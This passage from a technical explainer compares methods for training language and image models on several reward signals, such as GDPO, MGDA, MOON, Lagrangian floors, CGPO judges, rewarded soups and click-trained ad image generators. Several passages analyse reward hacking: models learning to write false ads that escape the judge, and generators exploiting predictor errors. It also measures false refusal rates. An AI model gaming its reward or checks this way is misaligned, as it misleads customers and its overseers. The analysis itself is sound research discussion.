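| | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from training at all, and GDPO adds a little more. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation also distinguishes totals of 1 and 2. Trained this way, the smaller model reached 29.3% accuracy but never learned the format, scoring 0% on it. A likely reason is that the correctness reward covers a range six times as wide as the format reward, and without the division nothing scales up the groups in which only the format varies.

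The second task was competition mathematics. One reward was for a correct answer and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens. The hardest test was AIME 2024, an American competition with 30 problems:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion | 29.8% correct, 91.5% too long | 23.1%, 10.8% | 29.4%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion | 55.4%, 85.6% | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
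| Qwen3, 4 billion | 63.7%, 71.3% | 54.6%, 2.5% | 56.9%, 0.1% |

GDPO beat GRPO on both signals for all three models, but every trained model was less accurate than its starting point. The length reward made answers much shorter but reduced accuracy, and the reduction was smaller with GDPO. Across five tests and three models, GDPO had fewer overlong answers in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and equal in one. The largest accuracy gain, 6.3 points on AIME, amounts to about two problems, so the length results are the stronger evidence.

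Training with GRPO also became unstable for the smallest model. After about 400 steps, its share of correct answers began to fall and its longest answers became much longer, while the version trained with GDPO kept improving.

On the third task, programming, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 24,000 problems, with rewards for the share of tests passed and for length. GDPO's programs passed 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points more tests than GRPO's on four benchmarks and were similar in length on most of them. With a third reward added for code that runs without errors, the two methods' pass rates were within 0.7 points of each other. However, GDPO's share of overlong answers was 2.7 to 4.1 points lower, and slightly fewer of its programs crashed or failed to compile.

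A new signal can also worsen results on another measure. Adding a third reward to GDPO reduced the share of faulty programs by 3.8 to 10.7 points, but it lowered the share of tests passed by 0.2 to 3.3 points.

### Signals that are easy to raise

Making an answer shorter is easier than making it correct. In the mathematics runs on the smallest model, both methods reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped.

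On the 7-billion-parameter model, Liu and colleagues found that giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better than any of the lower weights they tried. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME by at most 0.4 percentage points under GRPO and 1.3 under GDPO. The share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25.

The arithmetic may explain why the weight had so little effect. With two pass-or-fail signals, every length weight between 0 and 1 ranks the four kinds of answer in the same order: correct and short, correct and long, wrong and short, wrong and long. Changing the weight changes only the gaps between their scores. When all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, only the length signal varies. Ordinary GRPO then divides by a standard deviation proportional to the weight, so the weight cancels and 0.25 gives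 exactly the same advantages as 1.

The covariance rule from the previous section describes when a signal will suffer. For a weighted sum, a small step changes the average of signal m in proportion to:

Cov(rₘ, r) = w₁Cov(rₘ, r₁) + … + wₙCov(rₘ, rₙ)

Suppose that across a model's current ads, clicks have a variance of 1, accuracy has a variance of 0.25, and their covariance is −0.3. If both signals have a weight of 1, accuracy has a covariance of 0.25 − 0.3 = −0.05 with the total, so training lowers it. Doubling the weight on accuracy raises that covariance to 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so accuracy rises, and clicks still rise but more slowly. The model's outputs change during training, so weights that work at the start may fail later. Lu and Jiang found the same pattern on an instruction-following test, where helpfulness had the smallest covariance with the total and did not improve, while obeying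 explicit constraints had a far larger covariance and did improve.

Signals can saturate in an order that developers don't expect. On the tool-calling task, *SAW* (2026) found that the correctness reward levelled off quickly while the format reward was still changing. It therefore adjusts the weights during training instead of fixing them in advance.

### Balancing gradients

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) criticises GDPO because adding normalised advantages is still a form of weighting, and conflicting signals can still interfere with each other. Other methods work on the gradients. A signal's gradient is a list with one number for each of the model's internal weights, or parameters, giving the direction of change that raises the signal fastest. Two signals conflict if their gradients have a negative dot product, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

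Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradient is (4, 1) for clicks and (−1, 1) for accuracy. The gradients conflict, since their dot product is −3. Adding them gives a step of (3, 2), which raises clicks by about 14 units but lowers accuracy by about 1. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) instead steps along the shortest weighted average of the gradients. Here the weights are 0.2 for clicks and 0.8 for accuracy, so the step is (0, 1) and both signals rise by about 1. If the shortest average is zero, no small step improves both signals, and the method stops.

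Other methods choose the weights by treating the signals as parties to a bargain, as Nash-MTL does, or by trying to speed up whichever signal is improving most slowly, as FAMO does. Such methods often need extra computation, since those that work on separate gradients may need one backward pass through the network for each signal.

Lu and Jiang compared nine methods, including MGDA, Nash-MTL, FAMO and the plain weighted sum, on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. On Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, eight of them improved brevity and clarity but reduced accuracy, and the ninth failed to learn. On Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, most methods improved all three signals, and only the plain weighted sum lost accuracy. Among models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, accuracy fell on all except Qwen3. The choice of model seems to matter at least as much as the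 choice of method. Lu and Jiang suggest that training is more likely to stall when a model rarely writes the best answer at the start.

COVER monitors the covariance between each signal and the training update, and raises a signal's weight only when that covariance drops below a target. This reduced the interference between signals but didn't remove it. On the mathematics test, accuracy fell 10.1 points from its peak instead of 14.9, and ended at 43.5% instead of 35.8%. Where the signals already improved together, COVER ended at most 0.02 behind the plain weighted sum on any of them.

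*MOON* (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) changes how the gradients combine. MGDA and similar methods treat all the parameters as one long list, but most parameters in a language model form matrices, grids of numbers that stretch their input by different amounts in different directions. MOON limits how far an update can stretch the input in any direction, and its update reaches that limit in every direction. In the paper's example, two objectives have a combined gradient with stretches of 2 and 1. MGDA keeps that proportion, so at a limit of 1 its update has stretches of 1 and 0.5, and each objective improves by 2.5 per unit of step size. MOON's update has a stretch of 1 in both directions, and each objective improves by 3. Both methods weight the objectives equally here, so the gain comes entirely from the shape of the update.

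Most of the evidence for MOON is from outside language models. The researchers measured how far one network trained on several tasks fell short of separate networks trained on each:

| Benchmark | Plain weighted sum | FAMO | MOON |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYU-v2, three tasks on indoor photos | 5.6% worse | 4.1% better | 4.6% better |
| CityScapes, two tasks on street scenes | 14.1% worse | 6.9% worse | 1.5% worse |
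| CelebA, 40 facial attributes | 6.3% worse | 4.7% worse | 4.7% worse |
| QM9, 11 properties of molecules | 177.6% worse | 57.3% worse | 49.9% worse |

MOON matches or beats FAMO on all four, but on QM9 it still does far worse than separate networks, so better balancing doesn't remove the conflict. Zhou and colleagues also ran a small test on Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, using Lu and Jiang's three signals. They report competitive accuracy, high clarity and much shorter answers, but the final test had only 100 problems, and Lu and Jiang found that most methods already improved everything on this model. GDPO is not among Lu and Jiang's nine methods or MOON's competitors, so these results don't show whether balancing gradients works better than normalising rewards.

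Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, argue that insisting on progress for every signal is itself a mistake, because a model can get stuck at a poor compromise when the way to a better one requires a temporary loss. Their method looks at the advantages for each token. If one signal has a negative advantage while the weighted sum of the others, S, is positive, it shrinks the negative one by a factor:

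m = 2 / (1 + exp(S/τ))

With τ = 0.05, 54% of the penalty remains when S = 0.05 and only 4% when S = 0.2. Tan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to be helpful and harmless, and an AI judge gave it an average of 7.49 out of 10 for the two qualities. A model trained with a method based on MGDA scored 7.03, and one trained on a single signal scored 7.13. The results varied erratically with τ, and the researchers acknowledge that their method is only as reliable as its reward models.

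The method would be risky for advertising. Ad A for the kettle scores well on fluency, relevance and appeal, but badly on truth. The three favourable signals would outweigh the fourth, and the method would remove most of the penalty for the false guarantee.

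## Minimum standards, conditional rewards and adjustable models

Most of the methods in the previous section let a high score on one signal make up for a low score on another. That suits a developer who would give up a little fluency for more clicks, but not one who refuses to publish false guarantees no matter how many clicks they bring. Such a developer can set a minimum standard for quality, or reward clicks only when an ad is accurate. A developer who hasn't chosen a trade-off, or whose customers want different ones, can try to train a model whose trade-off can be adjusted after training.

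### A floor under average quality

Under a minimum standard, training raises the performance signal c as far as it can while average quality, E[q], stays at or above a floor b. The usual method is to write the goal and the condition as one formula, called a Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = E[c] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) − λ · ( b − E[q] )

Here λ, which is zero or more, sets the cost of each point of missing quality. For any fixed λ this is the same as training on the weighted sum c + λq, since b is a constant. The difference is that the training procedure chooses the weight. After each round it measures the average quality of the model's outputs and updates λ, with η as the step size:

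λ ← max( 0, λ + η · ( b − E[q] ) )

In the earlier kettle example, ad A, which makes a false guarantee, scores 0.9 for clicks and 0 for accuracy, while ad B scores 0.6 and 1. The reference model writes each ad half the time, β is 0.2, the accuracy floor is 90%, η is 1 and λ starts at 0.5. The best model for that λ writes ad A 27% of the time, so accuracy is 73%, which is 0.17 below the floor. The rule raises λ to 0.67, and the best model then writes ad A 14% of the time. Further updates bring λ to about 0.74, where the best model writes ad A 10% of the time and accuracy meets the floor.

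In theory, a well-chosen weight can produce any model that a floor can, because the set of achievable averages is convex. But a floor is a more convenient control. If the click scores doubled, a fixed weight of 0.74 would let ad A's share rise to 33%, whereas the rule would raise λ to 1.04 and keep the share at 10%.

The rule can also overshoot. With η = 10 in the same example, accuracy would go from 73% to nearly 100%, then 99%, then 51%. In the doctoral dissertation *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri (2025) notes that Lagrangian methods often enforce their conditions weakly or oscillate like this.

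Even when the rule works perfectly, the floor applies only to the average. λ falls whenever quality is above the floor, so the kettle model ends up writing the false guarantee as often as the floor allows. Training also concentrates false ads where they raise the click score most. Suppose there are ten products, and a false claim adds 0.1 to the click score for nine of them and 1.0 for the tenth. With the same β and floor, λ settles at about 0.8. Only 3% of the ads for the nine products are false, but 73% of the ads for the tenth are, and 90% of all the ads are still accurate.

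*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) sets floors of this kind. Its method, MOPO, learns without a reward model, from pairs of outputs that people have compared on each signal. It maximises the chance that people prefer the model's outputs on one main signal, and requires that chance to stay above a threshold on every other signal, each of which has its own λ.

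Estimates from a limited set of comparisons can be too optimistic, so a model that seems to meet a floor may fall below it in use. MOPO therefore applies the floor to a pessimistic estimate. It reweights the data to make the secondary signal look as bad as possible, within a limit on how far the data may shift from the original. It then trains the model to imitate the reference model's outputs, giving more weight to those that the best solution would produce more often.

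Because the right thresholds are unknown in practice, MOPO resets them during training to a fraction of what a recent version of the model achieved. This avoids a search for the right values, but the thresholds can fall as the model gets worse. If the fraction were 90% and quality fell to the new threshold after each reset, ten resets would lower a score from 0.60 to 0.21. A rule such as "no more than 1% false claims" therefore needs a fixed threshold.

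On a 7-billion-parameter model with three signals, Agnihotri and colleagues compared MOPO with PARM, a single model that takes the desired trade-off as an input, and with ordinary training on one signal:

| Method | Helpful | Humorous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only to be helpful | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
| PARM | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Training on a single signal harms the other two, and MOPO avoids this. MOPO does not beat PARM on every signal, because PARM is more harmless. In two-signal tests on five models, MOPO usually did better, though often by less than the variation between runs, and PARM was slightly better in at least one test on three of the models.

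In MOPO's length test, Agnihotri trained a model to keep its answers between a minimum and a maximum number of tokens. The mean length fell within the range every time, but individual answers could still be too long or too short.

### Requiring every output to pass

A year earlier, Meta had tried a stricter approach. In *The Perfect Blend*, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024) required every output to meet the standard and used a "mixture of judges" to check. Some judges are programs that compare a maths answer with the known one, run code against its tests, or count paragraphs when the user asked for a certain number. Others are language models that look for factual errors, unsafe content and needless refusals.

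Under this method, called CGPO, an output that fails any of the judges for its task earns a reward of zero. An output that passes them all earns:

σ( r(x, y) − r(x, ȳ) )

Here ȳ is a baseline answer to the same prompt. An answer that the reward model scores one point above the baseline gets a reward of 0.73. No reward can exceed 1, so a few overrated answers can't dominate an update. There is no λ to adjust, but the reward also shrinks as the model becomes more likely than the starting model to write that answer, and it reaches zero at a set limit.

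Xu and colleagues also sorted prompts into five tasks and chose a reward model, judges and a limit on drift to suit each one. Chat, instruction following, and maths and code shared a single reward model for helpfulness. They argue that a weighting such as 90% helpfulness and 10% harmlessness may work for ordinary questions but produce risky answers to dangerous ones. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with CGPO, and with PPO on one reward model for everything. The version of CGPO below is the one that did best at code:

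| | Before | PPO | CGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP coding test, no examples in the prompt | 51% | 0.2% | 63% |
| HumanEval coding test, no examples | 15% | 0.6% | 76% |
| MBPP, four examples in the prompt | 57% | 62% | 62% |
| HumanEval, four examples | 70% | 66% | 71% |
| Predicted user engagement | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Safety violations | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| False refusals | 16% | 12% | 4% |

PPO reduced scores on coding prompts without examples to almost zero. The same model did well when the prompt contained examples, so it could probably still program but had stopped giving its answers in a form the tests accept. Removing only the judges from CGPO made those scores collapse in the same way after about 180 training steps, which is good evidence that the judges had prevented the collapse.

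Some trade-offs remained even with the judges. CGPO with this training algorithm refused fewer harmless requests but broke the safety rules more often, even though the method in principle allows no violations. With another algorithm, it broke them only 1% of the time but refused 24% of harmless requests. The engagement score is weaker evidence than the coding scores, because it comes from the same predictor that the researchers used to build the engagement reward.

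A minimum standard for every output is only as reliable as the judge that checks it. Suppose 90% of a reference model's ads are true, 9.5% are false and caught by the judge, and 0.5% are false but undetected. True ads get a reward of 0.5, caught ones 0 and undetected ones 0.9. Under the KL-penalised objective with β = 0.1, the best model almost never writes false ads that the judge catches, but 23% of its ads are false and undetected.

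Strict judges can also reject good work. If an output has to pass five judges, and each independently fails 5% of good outputs, about 23% of good outputs get no reward. Baidu's RELATE turned its quality thresholds into softer rewards.

### Credit that depends on another score

CGPO makes the whole reward depend on passing the judges. A conditional reward does this to one signal only. The easier signal counts only when the harder one reaches a threshold t:

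easier reward = its usual value if the harder score is at least t, and 0 otherwise

Under GRPO, a plain length reward favours short answers even when every answer in the group is wrong, however small the reward's weight. A conditional length reward gives 2 to a correct short answer, 1 to a correct long answer and 0 to any wrong answer. If the whole group is wrong, every answer gets 0, and the model learns nothing about length from that group.

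Liu and colleagues tested this on their 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, with the length reward paid only for correct answers. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the results were:

| Training | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, plain length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, plain length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
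| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only GDPO with the conditional reward ended up more accurate than the untrained model, and its 2.3-point margin is less than one problem. The condition also led to more overlong answers. On four other tests, it changed GDPO's accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.9 points and increased overlong answers by 0.9 to 5.8 points. With GRPO, the condition increased overlong answers even more but raised accuracy only on AIME.

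Giving the length reward only to correct answers loosened the length limit more than cutting the weight on the plain reward did, even at a quarter of the original weight. The condition also made the weight work as a developer would expect, so that lowering it from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong answers. With the condition, correctness dipped only slightly early in training and then recovered.

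For ads, the rule would count predicted clicks only if the product page supports every claim. Ad A would then earn nothing, however many clicks it attracted, and ad B would earn 1.6. The order matters, because counting accuracy only for ads with many clicks would give no credit to an honest ad that few people click.

Conditional rewards work poorly when the model rarely meets the condition. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, about 85% of groups of 16 attempts contain no correct answer, and those groups give the model no training on length. A threshold on a graded score also makes the reward drop abruptly. If an ad needs 8 out of 10 for accuracy, one that scores 7.9 loses all credit for clicks, although no judge can reliably tell the two scores apart.

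### Averaging separately trained models

Floors and conditions both fix the trade-off before training, and changing it means training again. Rewarded soups, a method from 2023, leaves the choice until afterwards. Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025), in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, describe it in two steps. The developer makes one copy of the reference model for each signal and trains each copy on that signal alone. The developer then averages the copies, weight by weight:

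θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + … + λₙθₙ

Each θ stands for all of a model's internal weights, and the λ values, which here are mixing shares, add up to 1. The result is a single model of ordinary size. With three signals, there are 66 ways to divide the shares in steps of 10%, and a developer can build all 66 models from three training runs, whereas the weighted sum would need 66 runs.

Averaging models' weights is different from averaging their behaviour. For example, if a tiny network outputs the product of its two weights, a trained copy with weights of 2 and 0.5 and another with weights of 0.5 and 2 both output 1. Averaging the copies gives two weights of 1.25 and an output of about 1.56. Real copies start from the same model and may stay close enough for averaging to work, but Ghari and colleagues warn that when the signals conflict and the copies drift apart, the merged model can perform poorly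 on every signal. Xu and colleagues add that each separate reinforcement learning run takes a lot of compute and its results vary.

Ghari and colleagues keep the copies closer together with IterativeRS, which trains each copy for a few steps, averages the copies, restarts each one from the average, and repeats. Averaging after every step is the same as training on a weighted sum, because one step on each signal followed by an average equals one step on the averaged signals. Averaging only once, at the end, is the same as rewarded soups.

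They tested the method on designing small molecules, designing DNA sequences and summarising Reddit posts, with three equally important rewards for each task. The table gives the average reward, with a consistency score in brackets. For each output, consistency is the mean of its three rewards divided by their standard deviation, so a higher number means more even results.

| Method | Molecules | DNA | Summaries |
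|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 1.29 (4.19) | 0.567 (3.14) | 0.453 (4.55) |
| Rewarded soups | 1.31 (4.27) | 0.567 (3.82) | 0.473 (4.59) |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.68 (3.75) | 0.584 (2.47) | 0.452 (3.96) |
| IterativeRS | 1.40 (3.59) | 0.593 (3.83) | 0.485 (4.91) |

IterativeRS had the highest average reward on all three tasks, though it was the least consistent method on molecules. Rewarded soups did at least as well as the weighted sum, so merging after training did little harm to performance here.

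These comparisons have two weaknesses. The molecule and DNA figures cover only the outputs on each method's Pareto front. That makes sense in drug design, where a chemist needs a few excellent candidates, but an ad system also publishes ordinary outputs. For the summaries, the researchers tried seven sets of mixing shares for IterativeRS and rewarded soups and kept the best by reward-model score. The other methods did not get this selection.

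IterativeRS is also much less adjustable than rewarded soups. Its repeated averaging builds the chosen shares into every copy, so a developer who wants a very different balance has to train again.

### Writing the trade-off into the prompt

Rewards-in-Context, one of the methods in the table above, handles the trade-off in a single model. The developer scores a set of existing outputs on every signal, adds the scores to the prompts and fine-tunes the model to imitate the outputs. The model learns what an ad that scores 0.6 for clicks and 1.0 for accuracy looks like. Users then write the scores they want into the prompt.

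This needs only one training run of ordinary imitation. Its weakness is that the model learns from a fixed set of scored outputs and never tries out new ones for a reward. On molecules, where the model's initial training data differed from the scored data, it earned about half as much reward as the other methods. On DNA, where the two sets of data were similar, it beat both rewarded soups and the weighted sum. If a user requests scores that no example in the data achieved, such as very high clicks with perfect accuracy, the model has to guess.

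It is also unclear what users should ask for. Agnihotri and colleagues point out that people rarely state explicit weights and that a setting like "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" is hard to interpret.

A chosen weight also does not always have the expected effect. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on pairs of summaries to favour both quality and brevity. People had preferred the longer summary in 60% of the 92,858 examples. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, two methods based on weighted losses generally improved the more heavily weighted signal but worsened the other.

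Their own method, RACO, adjusts each update to help the signal that is doing worst, but caps each signal's influence on that correction at its chosen weight. It improved both signals, as measured by how strongly the model favoured the better summary in 2,000 held-out pairs. That test doesn't show whether the model writes better summaries, but a separate test on generated summaries, which compared quality with faithfulness to the source, also favoured RACO. The method still needs one training run for each set of weights.

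### Ranking outputs by dominance

*Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses the Pareto front during training. Its method, ParetoPO, samples a group of outputs for one prompt and gives rank 1 to those that no other output in the group dominates. It then removes these, gives rank 2 to the outputs that no remaining output dominates, and so on. Outputs in the worst rank get an advantage of 1, and each better rank gets one point more. Within a rank, a weighted sum then raises or lowers each output's advantage by at most half a point, so an output never gets a higher advantage than one in a better rank.

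Four kettle ads, with equal weights on the two signals and the largest allowed adjustment, would come out like this:

| Ad | Clicks | Accuracy | Rank | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises a lifetime guarantee | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Gives the facts | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Gives the facts, with one vague claim | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Dull and false | 0.4 | 0 | 3 | 1.0 |

The ad with the false guarantee gets more credit than a nearly accurate one because no other ad attracts as many clicks, so none dominates it. An output that beats all others on any one signal can't be dominated, even if a minimum standard would reject it.

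Ranking also becomes less useful as the number of signals grows. With ten unrelated signals, one output dominates another about once in a thousand comparisons, so in a group of 16 nearly every output gets rank 1 and the weighted sum decides the rest. Li and colleagues note that ranking such a small group takes little compute, but this doesn't help the ranking distinguish between outputs.

ParetoPO uses this ranking in its second stage. In the first stage, it trains on a weighted sum and multiplies the reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when new results extend the range of score combinations reached so far. The researchers applied it to models that solve problems with outside tools, and rewarded correct answers and few tool calls. On 500 maths problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model got 80.0% right with 0.9 calls per problem. A version trained only for correct answers got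 77.8% with 2.1 calls. Without the ranking, ParetoPO got 77.0% with 1.0 calls.

Accuracy still depended on the developer's weights, and fell to 71.5% when they were 0.2 on accuracy and 0.8 on economy. Accuracy and economy may also conflict less than truth and clicks do, since unnecessary tool calls can distract a model from the right answer. The evidence is therefore weak for cases where one signal improves mainly by damaging the other.

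### Cost and control

Suppose a developer has three signals and wants models at five different trade-offs. If each training run is the same length, and IterativeRS updates a copy for every signal at every step, the approximate costs are:

| Method | Training runs | Who sets the trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum or floor on the average | 5 | The developer, before training |
| ParetoPO | 5 | The developer, before training |
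| Rewarded soups | 3 | Whoever mixes the copies, after training |
| IterativeRS | 15 | The developer, mostly before training |
| Trade-off in the prompt | 1 | The user, at each request |

IterativeRS can reduce computation by updating the models for only some of the signals in each round. Rewarded soups requires work that is easy to overlook, because someone has to test each mixture before using it. Another approach avoids merging the separately trained models by combining their outputs during generation, but it requires running every model for each request.

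The adjustable methods are a poor fit for some standards, such as accuracy. An advertiser gains extra clicks from a false guarantee that harms its customers, so it shouldn't decide how much accuracy to give up. Length and tone are safer to leave adjustable. A developer could train every copy in a rewarded soup with zero reward for ads that make false claims, then let advertisers mix the copies to adjust tone. But a mixture can fail the standard even if each copy meets it, so the developer would also have to check the mixed model's ads for false claims.

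## Image generators trained on click rate and visual quality

An advertising image often comes from a chain of models. One model writes a description of a scene, and a diffusion model generates that scene around a photograph of the product. A developer can use click and quality scores to train either model or both. Google's patent is about training the diffusion model. The systems with published click results rely at least as much on training the model that writes the description.

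### Google's three losses

Google applied for its patent in April 2024 and received it in March 2026, as US 12579705. The training data consists of images with captions. The system adds noise to an image, the model tries to recover the image with the help of the caption, and three losses measure the result:

- The generation loss is the ordinary training loss of a diffusion model, such as the average squared error in the predicted noise. It keeps the model's pictures similar to its training images.
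- The performance loss falls as the predicted clicks or conversions rise.
- The quality loss falls as the predicted visual quality rises.

total loss = a · generation loss + b · performance loss + c · quality loss

The weights a, b and c set the trade-off. Like the KL penalty, the generation loss discourages unusual images, even ones that might attract many clicks.

Pretrained models predict the performance and quality of each image. Reinforcement learning would use only the score that such a model returns. Here the predictor is part of the loss, so training can calculate how each pixel affects the predicted clicks and adjust the generator accordingly. This extracts more information from each image, but it can also steer the generator more directly toward images that the predictor wrongly scores highly. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and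 colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier team's hypothesis that this makes such methods more prone to reward hacking.

Google suggests applying the performance and quality losses only at time steps 0.9 to 1.0, where the picture is nearly clean, because the predictors learned from clean images and their scores for noisy ones are unreliable. (Some papers count in the other direction, so that 1.0 is pure noise.) If training draws time steps evenly, the two losses affect only one training example in ten. They also probably act mostly on texture, sharpness and colour, because a diffusion model forms the composition before the details. At step 0.9 they can't change a kitchen into a beach, for example. Some of the effect may still spread to earlier steps, because all the steps share the same weights.

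"Late" can also refer to the stage of training. Google suggests leaving out the two losses until the model has trained for a certain number of iterations or can produce realistic images. This makes sense for a model trained from scratch, but there is little reason to wait with a pretrained model, the patent's main case, because it can already produce realistic images. The two rules are independent, so a developer could apply the losses from the first training iteration but only at the last denoising steps.

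Google presents lower image quality as a possible benefit, because a plainer or lower-resolution picture that attracts as many clicks takes less computing power and memory to produce. Quality in the patent means how good the picture looks, so a slight blur is harmless, but none of the three losses measures whether the picture is accurate. The patent's example image shows a couple lying on an inflatable mattress among flowers. If making the mattress look twice its real size raised the predicted clicks, the total loss would probably fall.

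The patent reports no experiments, so it offers no evidence about which weights work or how much quality a developer would lose. Its claims cover computing the three losses and using them to update the model. The weights and the timing appear only in the description.

### Repainting the background at Shopee

In the same year that Google filed, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *A New Creative Generation Pipeline for Click-Through Rate with Stable Diffusion Model*, described a working system at the shopping platform Shopee. It is called CG4CTR, and it changes only the background of a seller's photograph:

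1. A model locates the product, and Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, repaints everything else.
2. A prompt model chooses words for the new background, such as "electronic" or "minimalistic", according to the product and the user's age and gender.
3. The system generates ten images for each product. A reward model predicts the click-through rate of each, and the system keeps the best five.
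4. Training alternates between the two models. In one round, the image generator learns to imitate the images that the system kept. In the next, the prompt model learns to prefer the words that describe those images over the words that describe the rejected ones.

Retraining all of the image generator's weights would take a lot of compute, so Yang and colleagues train a LoRA, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen network. The reward model also stays frozen. In an offline test, the images the reward model ranked first for each product had a click-through rate 23.8% above the average of all the images. For two earlier ranking methods, the gains were 18.0% and 19.9%.

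In live use, Yang and colleagues compared the generated images with the sellers' own, in five product categories:

| Version | Change in click-through rate | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Before the training loop | +4.2% | +3.8% |
| After five rounds | +8.1% | +7.2% |
| After ten rounds | +10.4% | +9.7% |

The first row already includes some training on clicks, since the starting versions of both models learned from click records. Clicks were still rising after ten rounds, so the system was apparently not yet exploiting the reward model's errors enough to reduce real clicks. Choosing backgrounds for each type of user also mattered, since the full system gained only 7.2% in clicks and 6.9% in revenue without information about users.

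Sellers' photographs often have plain white backgrounds, which makes them an easy baseline to beat. The display system also favoured whichever of a product's images was performing best, so some of the gain probably comes from offering several images. A larger rise in clicks did not always come with a larger rise in revenue. For women's bags, clicks rose by 12.9% and revenue by 4.3%, while for women's shoes clicks rose by 7.0% and revenue by 9.0%.

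CG4CTR keeps the product's pixels unchanged, but it has no quality reward, so its training doesn't check whether the background suits the product.

### Keeping the background suited to the product

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *CTR-Driven Advertising Image Generation with Multimodal Large Language Models*, dealt with that problem at JD.com. Their system, CAIG, trains only the model that writes the background description, a 7-billion-parameter language model that also takes images as input. They had found that fine-tuning the image generator changed the content of the pictures much less than rewriting the description did. This gives reason to doubt how much Google's method could achieve, since its losses apply only to the last denoising steps.

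The description writer first learned to describe products and propose backgrounds from 1.2 million online shop examples. A copy then became the reward model. The reward model takes two images of the same product, along with details such as its title and category, and predicts which image has the higher click-through rate. Comparing images of the same product removes the effect of differences between products, as with Meta's pairs of ad texts.

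The reward model picked the right image in 58.6% of 1,528 test pairs from the company's data and 56.2% of 1,034 pairs from a public dataset. General models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o, did about as well as guessing. Noise in the click records helps explain the low scores. The training pairs included images with as few as 50 views. At a click rate of 1.5%, nearly half of images with 50 views would have no clicks, and a single click could decide which image counted as better. The test images had at least 1,000 views each, but 1,000 views would yield only about 15 clicks at that rate.

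Chen and colleagues then had the description writer propose two backgrounds for each of 32,000 products, generated both images, and trained the writer with DPO on the reward model's choices. Experienced advertising staff checked 1,000 products and judged that 84.2% of the backgrounds suited the product before this training, but 59.7% did after five passes through the data. A lively sports scene may bring clicks for running shoes, but the model had started to use such scenes for products like cosmetics.

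Their remedy, called product-centric preference optimisation, adds a second loss:

loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(d|p)/π₀(d|p)) − log(π(d|p′)/π₀(d|p′)) ] )

Here d is the winning description, p is the real product, and p′ is the same product with either 75% of its picture hidden or its text replaced with another product's. This loss compares two prompts for the same output, whereas ordinary DPO compares two outputs for the same prompt. The loss falls only when the description becomes more likely for its own product relative to the altered one, so making a sports scene equally more likely for shoes and lipstick doesn't reduce it.

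With both losses added at equal weight, the share of suitable backgrounds fell only to 79.8%. The second loss needs no human quality ratings, because the training procedure creates the mismatched examples itself. But it covers only how well the background fits the product, so it wouldn't penalize a floating armchair or a misleading size.

For a week, JD.com showed two generated images for each product in 44 categories, with more than 10 million views in total. The table gives the change in click-through rate compared with the model before click training:

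| Training | All categories | Beauty | Fashion | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both losses, with Shopee's reward model | +3.7% | +4.8% | +3.2% | +2.1% |
| DPO alone, with JD.com's reward model | +5.7% | +3.7% | +3.2% | +5.8% |
| Both losses, with JD.com's reward model | +7.4% | +9.5% | +7.6% | +3.2% |

The second loss seems to have increased clicks as well as protecting quality, although DPO alone did better for digital products. Staff had made sure that the displayed images had suitable backgrounds, so customers probably saw few mismatches, and the test can't show how they react to them. It also leaves out the cost of the checks, which would be much higher with DPO alone because about 40% of its backgrounds were unsuitable. In a separate A/B test with more than 60 million views, adding the generated images to the existing ones raised click-through rate by 2%.

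### Clicks from different people and different parts of the image

An average click rate hides differences in preference between groups of viewers. *One Size, Many Fits* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of shoe advertisements, where younger and older shoppers preferred different backgrounds. For each product, the system sorts shoppers into at most five groups by predicted taste. It then includes the image's target group in the input to both the description writer and the reward model, and trains with DPO on the reward model's choices within each group.

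The researchers, several of them from JD.com, compared this system with the two earlier ones for a week on 10,000 products:

| System | Click-through rate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, no click training | 1.46% | |
| CG4CTR | 1.43% | −2.1% |
| CAIG | 1.51% | +3.4% |
| Lu and colleagues, without group information | 1.48% | +1.4% |
| Lu and colleagues, with group information | 1.54% | +5.5% |

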